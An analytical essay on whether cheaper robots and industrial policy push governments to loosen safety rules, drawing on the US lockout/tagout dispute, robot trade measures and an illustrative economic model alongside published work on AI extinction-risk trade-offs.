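# How cheap automation changes states' incentives to tolerate unsafe AI systems

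## What it means for a state to tolerate unsafe AI

A factory in a high-wage country can make goods the country used to import, at a competitive price, if robots and artificial intelligence (AI) do enough of the work. Many governments now subsidise or protect such factories because they want to depend less on rivals. These governments also write the safety rules for the machines. Some of those rules cost money or slow production, so a government that wants the factories has a reason to loosen them. Governments may not act on that reason when AI systems are already in use, and even if they do, more people will not necessarily come to harm.

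### The American lockout rule

On 28 October 2026, US President Donald Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026). It sets no tariffs for now but orders trade talks, with tariffs and quotas possible after 180 days, according to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026). The White House argues that the country needs these machines to build aircraft, ships and munitions, and that American companies make too few of them. Within a few months of the proclamation, Heather Carroll, an executive at Path Robotics, which sells automation, said that the country needs automation to expand manufacturing at home (Compton and Curto, 2026, *Robots could boost US manufacturing as America races to keep pace*).

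Those robots also come under a 1989 safety rule known as lockout/tagout. Before a worker services a machine, the employer must have its power cut at a physical device such as a breaker or valve, usually with a lock to stop anyone from switching it back on. A stop button or computer command does not count. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, restated its reasons in *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for public comment: components fail, programs contain errors, power surges and magnetic fields interfere with the controls, and people misuse them. Supporters of computer-based controls answer that these cause less downtime and that staff need not clear a machine's programming each time they service it.

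OSHA now wants to relax the rule. Its 2026 agenda entry, reprinted in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, is labeled "Deregulatory" and schedules a proposal for November 2026. In it, OSHA argues that the present rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation and economic development", but does not mention foreign suppliers or national security. OSHA's stated reasons are economic, so it would be a mistake to assume that the government's strategic interest in robots led the agency to try to ease this rule on them.

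### Terms

Cheap automation means a fall in the cost of doing a task by robot or AI, relative to the cost of paying people to do it. A robot whose price stays the same therefore becomes cheap if wages rise. Deployed AI is an AI system in real use, in a factory, vehicle, office or public service, rather than still in development.

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, tariffs, public purchasing or lighter rules. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, link its recent growth to the green transition, fragile supply chains, the shortage of good jobs and competition with China. One common aim is reshoring, which means moving production back from abroad. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Further Action To Adjust Imports Of Aluminum* (2026) describes an example in which companies that promise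 to build, expand or refurbish smelters in the United States submit "onshoring plans" and, if their plans are approved, may import aluminium on a matching scale.

Countries often pursue reshoring because they want economic sovereignty, the ability to make or obtain vital goods and technology without depending on a rival. By this definition, a country that buys its robots from a dependable ally may be sovereign enough.

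Oversight means rules, approvals, inspections, incident reporting, enforcement and liability taken together. A state is tolerant when it accepts more risk from a strategic product than from a comparable ordinary one. A state that accepts equally dangerous machines in its chip plants and its bakeries may be negligent, but it is not tolerant in this sense.

### Forms of tolerance

A state can accept extra risk in at least six ways, and only some of them involve changing a law.

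- It can write no rule. Some 91 countries endorsed the declaration of the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, which, as Anda Bologa notes for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.
- It can exempt a product, firm or industry from a rule that binds others, as American regulators do for some driverless vehicles. In October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had restricted foreign-made robots in July, gave the chipmaker Intel a year's exemption to maintain and modify guided vehicles in its American chip factories, according to Huxiu's *从FCC限制到白宫公告* (2026).
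- Delay has much the same effect while it lasts. A 2024 rule halved the amount of silica dust that American miners may breathe, but a lawsuit has held up enforcement and the mine regulator now plans to revise the rule, as Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reports.
- Inspectors can enforce a rule weakly or unevenly. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that employers need no lockout where they can show that automated controls prevent an unexpected start. Since then OSHA has struggled to enforce the rule consistently in highly automated plants, the lawyer Lawrence Halprin told 3E's *LOTO 4.0*.
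- Officials can keep accident records secret, or stop collecting them. OSHA plans to end the duty to report certain injuries at mechanical power presses, because it believes the reports do little to prevent injuries.
- Legislators can cap liability, as the US Congress did for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Some forms of toleration leave much better evidence than others. An exemption produces an order with a date and a name on it, while a failure to write a rule or carry out an inspection leaves no record. Any count of cases will therefore probably overrepresent exemptions relative to neglect.

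### Why a looser rule can leave people just as safe

A state may remove a rule because it duplicates another. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to take machinery out of the direct reach of the EU's AI Act to avoid regulating the same machines twice. If the remaining law requires the same protection, the change removes only paperwork.

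A regulator can also grant an exemption without accepting extra risk, if an equally effective safeguard replaces the required one. In 2016 OSHA let Nucor Steel Connecticut do without the usual lock for one task, grinding the rolls of a steel mill. Workers instead take a key out of the control system and keep it in a group lockbox, and the machine cannot restart without it. Safety relays monitor the system, a fault puts it into a safe state, and workers check that the power is off by trying to start the machine. OSHA judged this arrangement as effective as a full lockout.

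Automated safeguards may also protect workers better than manual ones. Melissa Peters, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that laser scanners and light curtains can detect a worker and make a machine safe faster and more reliably than a worker following manual steps. A padlock doesn't protect workers who skip it, and Peters said many serious incidents happen during quick jobs such as clearing a jam, when people feel pressure not to shut everything down. Adele Abrams, a lawyer and safety professional who has handled hundreds of workplace deaths, agrees that the rule needs an update, but she told 3E about a computer-based lockout that nearly killed an electrician. A contractor and the host company had misunderstood each other about the shutdown, and equipment that the crew believed was off came back on while the electrician was working on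 it.

Peters offers an argument and Abrams describes an incident, but neither gives the injury rates needed to resolve the dispute. A fair comparison would measure injuries under lockout as workers actually practise it, including skipped locks, against injuries under computer control as companies actually run it, including misunderstandings.

Robots can also make work safer by keeping people away from it. The traditional industrial robot welds or lifts behind a locked door, so the main danger comes during maintenance. That advantage shrinks as more robots work outside enclosures. OSHA noted in 2019 that newer robots move around the floor, work beside people, or are worn as exoskeletons.

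### Three tests

A looser rule alone is weak evidence that a state is tolerating unsafe AI for strategic reasons, so a case has to pass three tests before it counts.

There must be a recorded strategic motive, meaning a law, decree, speech or internal document in which officials tie the lighter treatment to home production or to dependence on a rival. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, came close in an April 2026 speech, when he promised to push for exempting industrial AI, where possible, from a "regulatory straightjacket" (Daily Maverick 2026, carrying Reuters). The German Federal Government's *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026) adds that he expected AI to cut costs and strengthen industrial competitiveness. This doesn't amount to a sovereignty motive, since a competitive industry can depend heavily on foreign suppliers. The lockout proposal is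 even further from meeting the test. Even a recorded motive that fully meets it is weak evidence, because officials can cite "national security" to justify things they wanted to do anyway.

To count as tolerance, oversight must also have been weaker than for comparable goods, meaning ordinary products with a similar hazard in the same country at the same time. The comparison can cover the rules themselves, the wait for approval, inspections per site, or fines for similar violations. A single case is weak evidence. After a worker's amputation at Fuyao's glass factory in Ohio, the company agreed to $399,999 in penalties, outside audits and more safety staff, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation* (2026). This shows that enforcement still exists at a factory of the kind that reshoring is meant to bring, but judging whether it is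 as strict as elsewhere requires knowing what a factory in another industry would have paid for a similar violation.

General deregulation fails this test. The agenda that contains the lockout proposal also includes plans to drop lighting requirements on construction sites and rules for mines' blacksmith shops, which nobody regards as strategic. A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to eliminate ten regulations for each new one. The lockout rule covers ordinary machinery as well as robots, so on present evidence its relaxation looks like part of a broad programme rather than special treatment for robots.

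Finally, risk or harm must have risen. Injury counts, near misses, failure rates and measured exposure can all show this, if they get worse after the change and become worse than at the comparator. Injuries are not required, because a state can take a bad risk without anyone being hurt. The number of broken rules is a poor measure of risk. For example, *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) attributes over 70% of lockout violations to missing paperwork rather than missing locks, though its author appears to work for a vendor in the field.

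This last test is the hardest to pass, partly because some harm appears late. Silica dust can take decades to ruin a miner's lungs, and by then the officials who delayed the limit have usually left. Sudden injuries are visible at once, but they are rare, which makes a change in the danger hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that one industrial robot in 20,000 causes a serious injury each year. Stan reports that the United States installed almost 38,500 of them in 2025, so that year's robots would cause about two serious injuries annually. If a looser rule doubled the danger, the expected number would rise to about four. But even if the danger stayed the same, four or more injuries would occur by chance in roughly one year out of eight. An investigator would need several years of data, or many more robots, to tell whether the danger had risen.

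Nobody can directly observe whether a stricter rule would have prevented an accident, either. The best substitute is a comparison with a similar place that kept the rule, but often no such place exists. Even basic injury counts may be missing. In 2019, thirty years after the lockout rule, OSHA was asking the public whether it knew of any workers injured or killed by robots through a release of hazardous energy. A case can therefore pass the first two tests by showing weaker oversight for strategic reasons, yet leave the third unresolved because the danger is unproven.

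### Competing explanations

The simplest hypothesis is that cheap automation makes governments laxer. While high wages keep a factory from opening, a strict rule on robots doesn't reduce the country's production. Once robots make the factory viable, the same rule may determine which country it opens in. The change in tone at international summits fits this hypothesis. Governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 talked about testing and evaluation, while CEPA points out that the New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". Still, diplomats can change their vocabulary for many reasons, and a summit declaration doesn't show how strictly governments inspect factories.

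Cheap automation might instead make governments stricter. A country that relies on robots has more to lose if they fail or if an enemy can tamper with them, and savings on labour leave more money for safeguards. In July 2026 the United States banned foreign-made humanoid robots, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). Huxiu adds that the restriction covers new models of certain advanced robots, while models with existing approval stay on sale. The October proclamation cites cybersecurity weaknesses in some foreign components. But a ban by country of origin is an odd safety rule, since an American robot with the same fault would escape it. The ban is evidence that automation makes governments stricter only if American robots face tougher checks too.

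Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, argues that Washington is intervening heavily in AI, not deregulating it. The government reduces the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets and buys stakes in key firms. Chen's correction is fair, but a state can spend heavily on an industry without inspecting it closely. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a project by the research centre CERRE that Amazon, Microsoft and others supported, treats harm prevention, industrial policy and digital sovereignty as separate aims that governments must trade off against each other.

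Automation costs may matter less than elections, accidents and lobbying. The lockout rule is good evidence for this. Haynes Boone's *OSHA's Proposed Changes to Lockout/Tagout Rule Issued* explains that in 2016 OSHA proposed a change in the opposite direction, which would have made it harder for employers to rely on automated controls in place of a lock. A change of president could explain this reversal more easily than a gradual fall in the cost of robots. Fuyao's safety overhaul followed an accident, and heise online's *Chancellor Merz* notes that the chancellor's call for easier AI rules met demands from industry.

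These hypotheses predict different patterns. If cheap automation makes governments laxer, rules should loosen mainly for goods that officials call strategic, soon after robots make domestic production viable, and regardless of which party governs. If it makes them stricter, domestically made strategic systems should face more checks than ordinary ones. If politics matters more, rules should loosen across the board after some elections and tighten after accidents, regardless of costs. More than one hypothesis can be true in the same country at the same time. In July 2026, the United States both barred new foreign robots and announced its plan to relax the lockout rule.

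## How a government weighs safety rules when automation gets cheaper

Cheaper robots have two opposing effects on a government's incentives. A strict safety rule may now keep out a factory that could otherwise open, but each unit produced also leaves more money for safeguards. The small model below, an original illustration for one country and one product, shows when each effect is stronger. Readers can check every step, but the numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real industry.

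### A one-country model

Suppose a country buys electric motors from abroad at a price *p*. A plant run mostly by robots could make them at home for *c* each, before the cost of obeying safety rules. The government chooses how strict those rules are, on a scale *s* from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule anyone proposes). Obeying them costs the producer *k* times *s* per motor. The remainder is the production margin:

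*m* = *p* − *c* − *ks*

Output equals the margin because some plants sit close to their customers, while others have extra costs for land or transport. If those extra costs are evenly spread, each increase in the margin brings in a few more plants. The best-placed plant keeps almost the whole margin as profit and the last one to open makes no profit, so the producers' combined profit is the area of a triangle, *m*²/2. When the margin is zero or negative, nobody produces.

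Two more things matter to the government, and neither appears in the producers' accounts. Making each motor causes some expected harm, *h*(*s*), which is the money value of the injuries and damage it is likely to bring. Workers and the public bear it, and it falls as the rules get stricter. Each motor also carries a sovereignty premium, *g*, the extra value the government places on a unit made at home. The government therefore picks *s* to make this total as large as possible:

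*m*²/2 + *m*(*g* − *h*)

Now let the government tighten the rule slightly. The margin shrinks by *k* for each unit of strictness, which costs the producers *km*. Output shrinks by *k* as well, and with it goes the public value of the lost motors, *k*(*g* − *h*). Against that, every motor still in production is safer, a gain of −*h*′(*s*) times *m*, where −*h*′(*s*) is the harm per motor that a little more strictness prevents. The government stops tightening when the gain no longer exceeds the two losses. Setting them equal and dividing by *m* gives the condition

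−*h*′(*s*) = *k*[1 + (*g* − *h*)/*m*]

The last increase in a safety rule's strictness has to prevent harm worth its compliance cost plus the sovereignty value lost when the rule pushes plants out of business. That loss is large when the margin is thin, because a small rise in costs then closes a large share of the industry.

### A worked example

Suppose imports cost 100, full strictness adds 10 to the cost of a motor, and the premium is 30. Expected harm per motor is 20(1 − *s*)², where *s* is strictness. A motor made under no rule therefore causes expected harm of 20, and the first safety measures prevent the most harm.

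When the automated cost is 90, the margin is 10*u*, where *u* = 1 − *s* is the part of the strictest rule that the government leaves out. The condition then reduces to 6*u*² − *u* − 3 = 0, which gives *u* ≈ 0.80 and a strictness of about 0.20. The same steps give the other rows. The last column shows what the government would choose for an ordinary product with the same costs and hazards but no sovereignty premium.

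| Automated cost *c* | Strictness *s* | Output *m* | Harm per motor *h* | Total harm *m* × *h* | Strictness with no premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 12.7 | 101 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 133 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 163 | 0.75 |

So cheaper automation makes this government stricter. At a cost of 90, the strictest rule would use up the entire gap between home cost and import price, and the government requires an extra safeguard to prevent harm worth 3.2 times its price. At 60 it requires 1.8 times, and at 30 it requires 1.4 times.

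The pressure to relax safety rules is strongest when home production is barely viable. Suppose a country set its strictness at 0.75 when it imported all its motors. That rule blocks no production as long as home plants couldn't compete anyway. But once the automated cost drops to 95, only the rule keeps plants closed, and the government does best by cutting strictness to about 0.06. At automated costs between 97 and 100, it would have no rule at all. Strictness therefore drops suddenly when home production becomes viable, then rises as costs keep falling. The range with no rule depends on the harm function chosen here, in which the first safeguards prevent only a limited amount of harm. If they prevented a great deal, the government would keep some rule at every automated cost.

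Total harm still rises, because output grows eightfold between the top row and the bottom one while harm per motor falls by four-fifths. To keep total harm at 101, the government would need a strictness of about 0.61 at a cost of 60, and 0.72 at a cost of 30. It chooses not to because it judges the extra motors to be worth the extra injuries. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier work by Holland and colleagues on a related effect, in which a standard that limits harm per unit of output can itself induce firms to expand. In the motor example, the standard holds output back and cheap robots drive the expansion, but in both cases total harm can rise even as each unit becomes safer.

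Whether risk or harm appears to have risen depends on what is counted. An investigator who counted total injuries in the motor industry would find them up by about 60% and might blame lax rules, even though the rules had become three times as strict. Injuries per motor, or per robot, would correctly reflect the stricter rules, but would be a misleading measure of harm in a town where the number of motor plants had multiplied.

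### What the sovereignty premium does

The table also shows tolerance, measured as the gap in strictness between the strategic product and the ordinary one. At a cost of 90, strictness is 0.20 for the strategic product and 0.83 for the ordinary one. The gap narrows to 0.56 against 0.76 at a cost of 60, and to 0.64 against 0.75 at 30. The tolerance in this example comes from the premium, and it gradually disappears as automation gets cheaper.

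For the ordinary product, which has no premium, the government instead gets slightly laxer as robots get cheaper. The last plant to open earns no profit and causes some harm, so the country is better off without it. Discouraging that plant is a second benefit of the rule, but this benefit matters less as the margin widens. Strictness ends up near 0.75 for both products, where one more unit of compliance cost prevents exactly one unit of harm.

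Cheaper automation tightens the rules if the premium is above 1.25, which is the harm per motor at that strictness, and loosens them slightly if the premium is below it. So the hypothesis that cheap automation makes governments laxer holds in this model when home production first becomes viable. After that, it holds only for goods that the government hardly cares about making at home, and the effect is small.

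### Cheaper imports and a rising premium

The result depends on import prices staying at 100 while the cost of making motors at home falls. Import prices may fall too, since foreign producers can buy the same robots. If the automated cost drops from 90 to 60 and the import price drops from 100 to 70, the margin doesn't change, so strictness stays at 0.20, output at 8 and total harm at 101. If the import price drops to 65 instead, strictness falls to about 0.06. Strictness depends on the country's cost advantage over its suppliers, so a government may have as little room for safety rules after ten years of progress in robotics as it had before.

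The premium can also rise, for example if a trade embargo or a war persuades ministers that home production is worth far more than they had thought. With the automated cost at 60, doubling the premium from 30 to 60 cuts strictness from 0.56 to 0.39 and roughly doubles total harm, from 133 to about 272. This doesn't fully cancel the benefit of cheaper robots. The premium would have to reach about 95, nearly the price of an imported motor, to bring strictness back down to 0.20, where it stood when the automated cost was 90.

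A government that loosens its safety rules as robots get cheaper may be reacting to cheaper imports or to a new fear of dependence. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and the model predicts the same response to both. An analyst would need import prices to identify the first and a record of official motives to identify the second.

### Many copies failing together

The analysis so far has assumed that twice as many motors cause twice as much harm, which is reasonable for injuries like crushed fingers. Tsoy (2026) makes a similar assumption in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical study of firms that buy access to a language model. There, accidents grow in proportion to use, but the assumption covers only lesser errors, such as bad advice to customers, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Proportional harm is a poor assumption for robots that all run the same software,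 because one faulty update can hit every plant on the same day. Hospitals, repair crews and spare parts would then all be in short supply.

If total harm instead rises with the square of output, doubling the number of motors quadruples the harm. We set the two versions to give the same total harm at an output of 8, roughly where the example began. A government that understands how harm rises becomes much stricter as automation gets cheaper. Its chosen strictness goes from 0.28 to 0.88 to 0.95, and total harm falls from 67 to 36 to 22. So correlated failure alone is not a reason to expect more harm.

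If the government keeps assuming that harm is proportional, it picks the same strictness as in the table, but the true totals are about 100, 570 and 1,290. Its estimate is correct at the first step, so it gets no early warning. It would learn of its mistake from an accident that hit many plants at once, or from incident reports detailed enough to show that separate sites had the same fault.

### When AI makes testing cheaper

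Automation can lower the cost of obeying a rule as well as the cost of making the product. An AI system might simulate thousands of faults overnight, or inspect every weld where a person could check one in fifty. The model represents this cheaper compliance as a lower *k*. With the automated cost at 90, reducing *k* from 10 to 5 raises strictness from 0.20 to 0.47 and cuts total harm from 101 to 42. With the automated cost at 60, the same reduction raises strictness from 0.56 to 0.77 and cuts total harm from 133 to 37.

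Cheaper compliance thus reduces total harm, while cheaper production does not. With the automated cost at 60, harm falls even though output rises slightly, from 34.4 to about 36. A government that wants both factories and safety would do well to spend part of its automation subsidies on better testing and safeguards. Supporters of computer-based controls in the American lockout dispute are in effect arguing that *k* has fallen. If they are right, the sensible response is a rule that requires the same protection by cheaper means.

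If an AI inspector passes faulty machines, compliance costs less but the rule no longer prevents the harm it used to, even though the factory looks as strict as before on paper. The only way to tell whether the saving is real is to compare injuries, or how many deliberately planted faults are caught, under the old and new inspection methods.

### Jones's model of growth and survival

The best-known economic model of this kind deals with a much larger danger, human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, a society decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% figure for illustration.

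The solution is to run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk rate, and then stop. With growth of 10% and risk of 1%, that ratio is 10. By the usual estimates, a year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the value today is roughly 6. The AI should therefore run until people are rich enough for the value of a year of life to reach 10.

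How long that takes depends on risk aversion, the rate at which extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption brings the same gain in satisfaction (economists call this log utility, a risk aversion of 1), the value of life rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, satisfaction approaches an upper limit and the value of life rises much faster. Society then stops using the AI after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, the ratio is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the AI should not run at all, whatever the risk aversion.

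A fuller version of Jones's model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. In this version, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and society accepts it only if the chance of extinction is below a cut-off. Jones also considered an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once, and one that halves the ordinary death rate.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
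|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, infinite wealth justifies surprisingly little more danger than fast growth does when risk aversion is 2 or 3, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify far more danger. Death rates and extinction risk both affect years of life, so a lower death rate can offset a higher extinction risk without the diminishing value that extra wealth has.

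In both Jones's model and the motor model, a planner accepts more danger until the next gain is no longer worth it. The motor model keeps the value of a life constant while the marginal trade-off between gain and danger changes, whereas Jones's keeps growth and risk per year constant while the value of life rises. Jones's model also has no rival country and no premium for making things at home, so its cut-offs can't be read as limits that a government worried about dependence would respect. The cut-offs depend heavily on risk aversion, for which empirical estimates vary. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, place most of those estimates above 1.

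Growiec and Prettner extend the calculation to AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. With growth of 30% a year and the future discounted at 3% a year, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of about 45% under log utility, but about 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5. They also let extinction risk build up as consumption grows. At a risk aversion of 1.5 or more, the planner then rejects the AI unless the link between consumption and risk is almost zero.

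### Safety as something richer societies buy more of

If the value of life rises with income, a country that automation makes richer should want stricter rules for that reason alone. In the motor model, with an automated cost of 60, doubling the value placed on each injury raises strictness from 0.56 to 0.77 and cuts injuries by about three-quarters. That cut is enough to reverse the rise in total harm, which cheaper production alone could not do.

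Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) base their argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* on this effect, which they summarize as "Safety is a luxury." In their model, technology raises both the consumption available to a society and the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A planner can lower that chance by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process. At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor enough to value every bit of consumption highly and the future they would be protecting is not yet worth much. The danger therefore rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner sacrifices a growing share of consumption and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

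With a risk aversion of 1.5 and other values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose for illustration, the danger of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, counting from today, is about 65%. If risk aversion is 1 or less, the danger never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The early phase with no sacrifice, like the stretch with no rule in the motor example, comes from a technical choice about how much the first bit of safety achieves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a small change to the formula removes this phase.

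The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. If a dangerous technology already exists, halting growth means living with it indefinitely, while growth brings technical fixes sooner and provides the wealth to pay for safety. Industrial ministries could cite this to support rapid deployment, but the argument depends on the government tightening its rules as the country gets richer. A government that leaves its rules unchanged gets only the safety benefit of earlier technical fixes.

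In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. The best level of spending also depends on how much of the risk the money can remove. In the baseline case, with a 1% risk over ten years of which half is avoidable, a rich country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year. The best level averages 8.1% across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, none of which count future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

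In a third of those simulations, though, the best spending is zero, because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Wealth raises what a society will pay for safety only if the spending works.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds an opposing effect. The less likely people think humanity is to survive, the less weight they give the future and the less reason they have to invest in protecting it. This could matter for frontier models if leaders come to see catastrophe as likely. It hardly applies to factory robots, because their accidents don't threaten humanity's survival.

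These papers work out what a careful planner would choose, but they don't test whether governments tighten their rules as they get richer. A rich government that strongly fears dependence could still choose lax rules.

### What the one-country model leaves out

The model's most important omission is politics. Its government counts every injury in full, but a real government may not if the people hurt have little influence. With the automated cost at 60, a government that counts only half the harm lowers strictness from 0.56 to 0.19, and actual harm rises from 133 to nearly 500. This increases harm more than doubling the sovereignty premium does. Growiec and Prettner raise a similar worry about extinction risk, arguing that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision and that their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks.

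The model also assumes the government can reset its rules at no cost whenever the price of robots changes. In practice, a plant designed for loose rules is expensive to rebuild, and its owners will resist stricter ones. If strictness stays at the 0.20 that suited a struggling new industry while the automated cost falls to 30, total harm reaches about 860 instead of 163. A temporary concession therefore becomes much more dangerous if nobody withdraws it. An expiry date or a clause that tightens the rule as output grows would help.

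A real government also doesn't know how much harm a given rule prevents. Gan studies that problem for frontier AI, where a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay, without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, an unprotected final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. At the assumed productivity, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17 months to close that gap, and it has 30 months before the deadline to do all its work. If research turns out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

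Gan proposes that the lab do safety research first and then follow its original path. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. Near the lowest productivity at which this works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on a forecasting group's judgments, so they are illustrative too. But as in the motor example, cheaper machines leave more to spend on protection for the same output.

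Firms have their own reasons to be careful, which the model leaves out. Tsoy finds that businesses using a language model to compete for customers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it does not collect the full benefit. Minimum standards raise safety at both levels, but strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. This exit is the firm-level version of the thin margin, and it suggests that the same rule may be harmless to an established supplier but force out a new domestic one.

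The single-country model represents other countries only as a price. In reality, they change their own rules and race to build the same systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI as capable as people. When the market is large enough, firms race even though winning has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. A single-country model can't capture this kind of race because its government never has to guess what anyone else will do.

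The model also counts only added harm, not the injuries that expansion could prevent. Robots may take over work that used to injure people, and a motor made at home may replace one made in a more dangerous factory abroad. Counting those avoided injuries would lower *h* and make expansion look better. Finally, the model assumes that automation makes motors cheaper to produce at home than to import. In many industries this may not be true, and a government could then relax its rules and still get no factory.

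## Whether robots and subsidies bring production home

In the motor example, cheaper robots were enough to make home production competitive, but real factories also need suppliers, engineers and steady orders. Research so far suggests that automation helps companies bring production home when something else, such as a trade dispute, gives them a reason to leave foreign suppliers. The evidence is mixed on whether cheap robots alone can bring production home.

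### Robot prices and numbers

An industrial robot cost roughly $31,000 on average in 2024. This estimate divides the $16.7 billion value of a year's installations by the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024. The $16.7 billion figure comes from *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's own association. The buyer also has to pay to redesign the process around the robot, connect it to other machines and train staff. Helper (2026), an economist who testified to Congress in April 2026, notes that even a small manufacturer's investment can easily exceed $1 million. These other costs are falling too. The head of Formic, which installs robots in factories, told Helper that the company had cut the cost of deployment by about 60%.

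Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and now use 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. These were the six largest markets:

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
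| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that robot installations across the European Union fell by 11%. European manufacturers could buy much the same robots as everyone else, so affordable robots were not enough to make them expand.

Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers, gives a different ranking. IFR (2026) puts South Korea first with 1,066, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469, against a world average of 152. For 2024, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives 307 for the United States and 231 for the EU. China's figure depends heavily on the estimate of its factory workforce. It ranked third with 470 in Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016*. After China's statistics bureau updated its employment data, IFR put the country 22nd with 166,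 according to Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*. The density fell because the new data counted many more factory workers.

High robot density is poor evidence that production has returned. A country that closes its clothing factories and keeps its car plants will have more robots per worker without making anything new.

China's robots also affect American factories, because they help set the price of the imports those factories compete with. Beard (2026), who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, told Congress that Chinese hardware is generally 5 to 10 times cheaper than American hardware. He blames China's investment in robots as well as its lower wages. Beard sells robots to American manufacturers and was asking for subsidies, so he had reason to stress the gap. But even a gap half that size would be hard to close with cheaper robots alone.

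### Studies of robots and reshoring

IFR expects trade and industrial policy to move more factories to high-wage countries, creating a need for robots there. It gives no figures for this relocation.

The best recent American evidence fits that order. *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* (Firooz, Leduc and colleagues, 2025), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examines how industries responded when trade policy became harder to predict. It combines industry data from 2004 to 2022 with an index of trade uncertainty based on news coverage. It compares industries that relied heavily on imported parts and materials in 2004 with those that hardly used them, looking at how each group changed as uncertainty rose.

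The industries that relied more on imports cut their imported inputs more than other industries did, and added more robots per worker. Their productivity also improved relative to the others, while employment barely differed. Firooz and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only on a chart, where none exceeds about 6%, and warn that some of the estimates are imprecise.

In this study, trade uncertainty gave companies a reason to change suppliers, and robots helped them limit the cost. The study doesn't show what would have happened if robots had become cheaper without that uncertainty. Because it compares industries with one another, it also doesn't show whether total US production rose. Firooz and colleagues cite earlier research in which trade uncertainty reduced investment and production across the economy. An industry could therefore become less dependent on imports while the country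 as a whole produced less.

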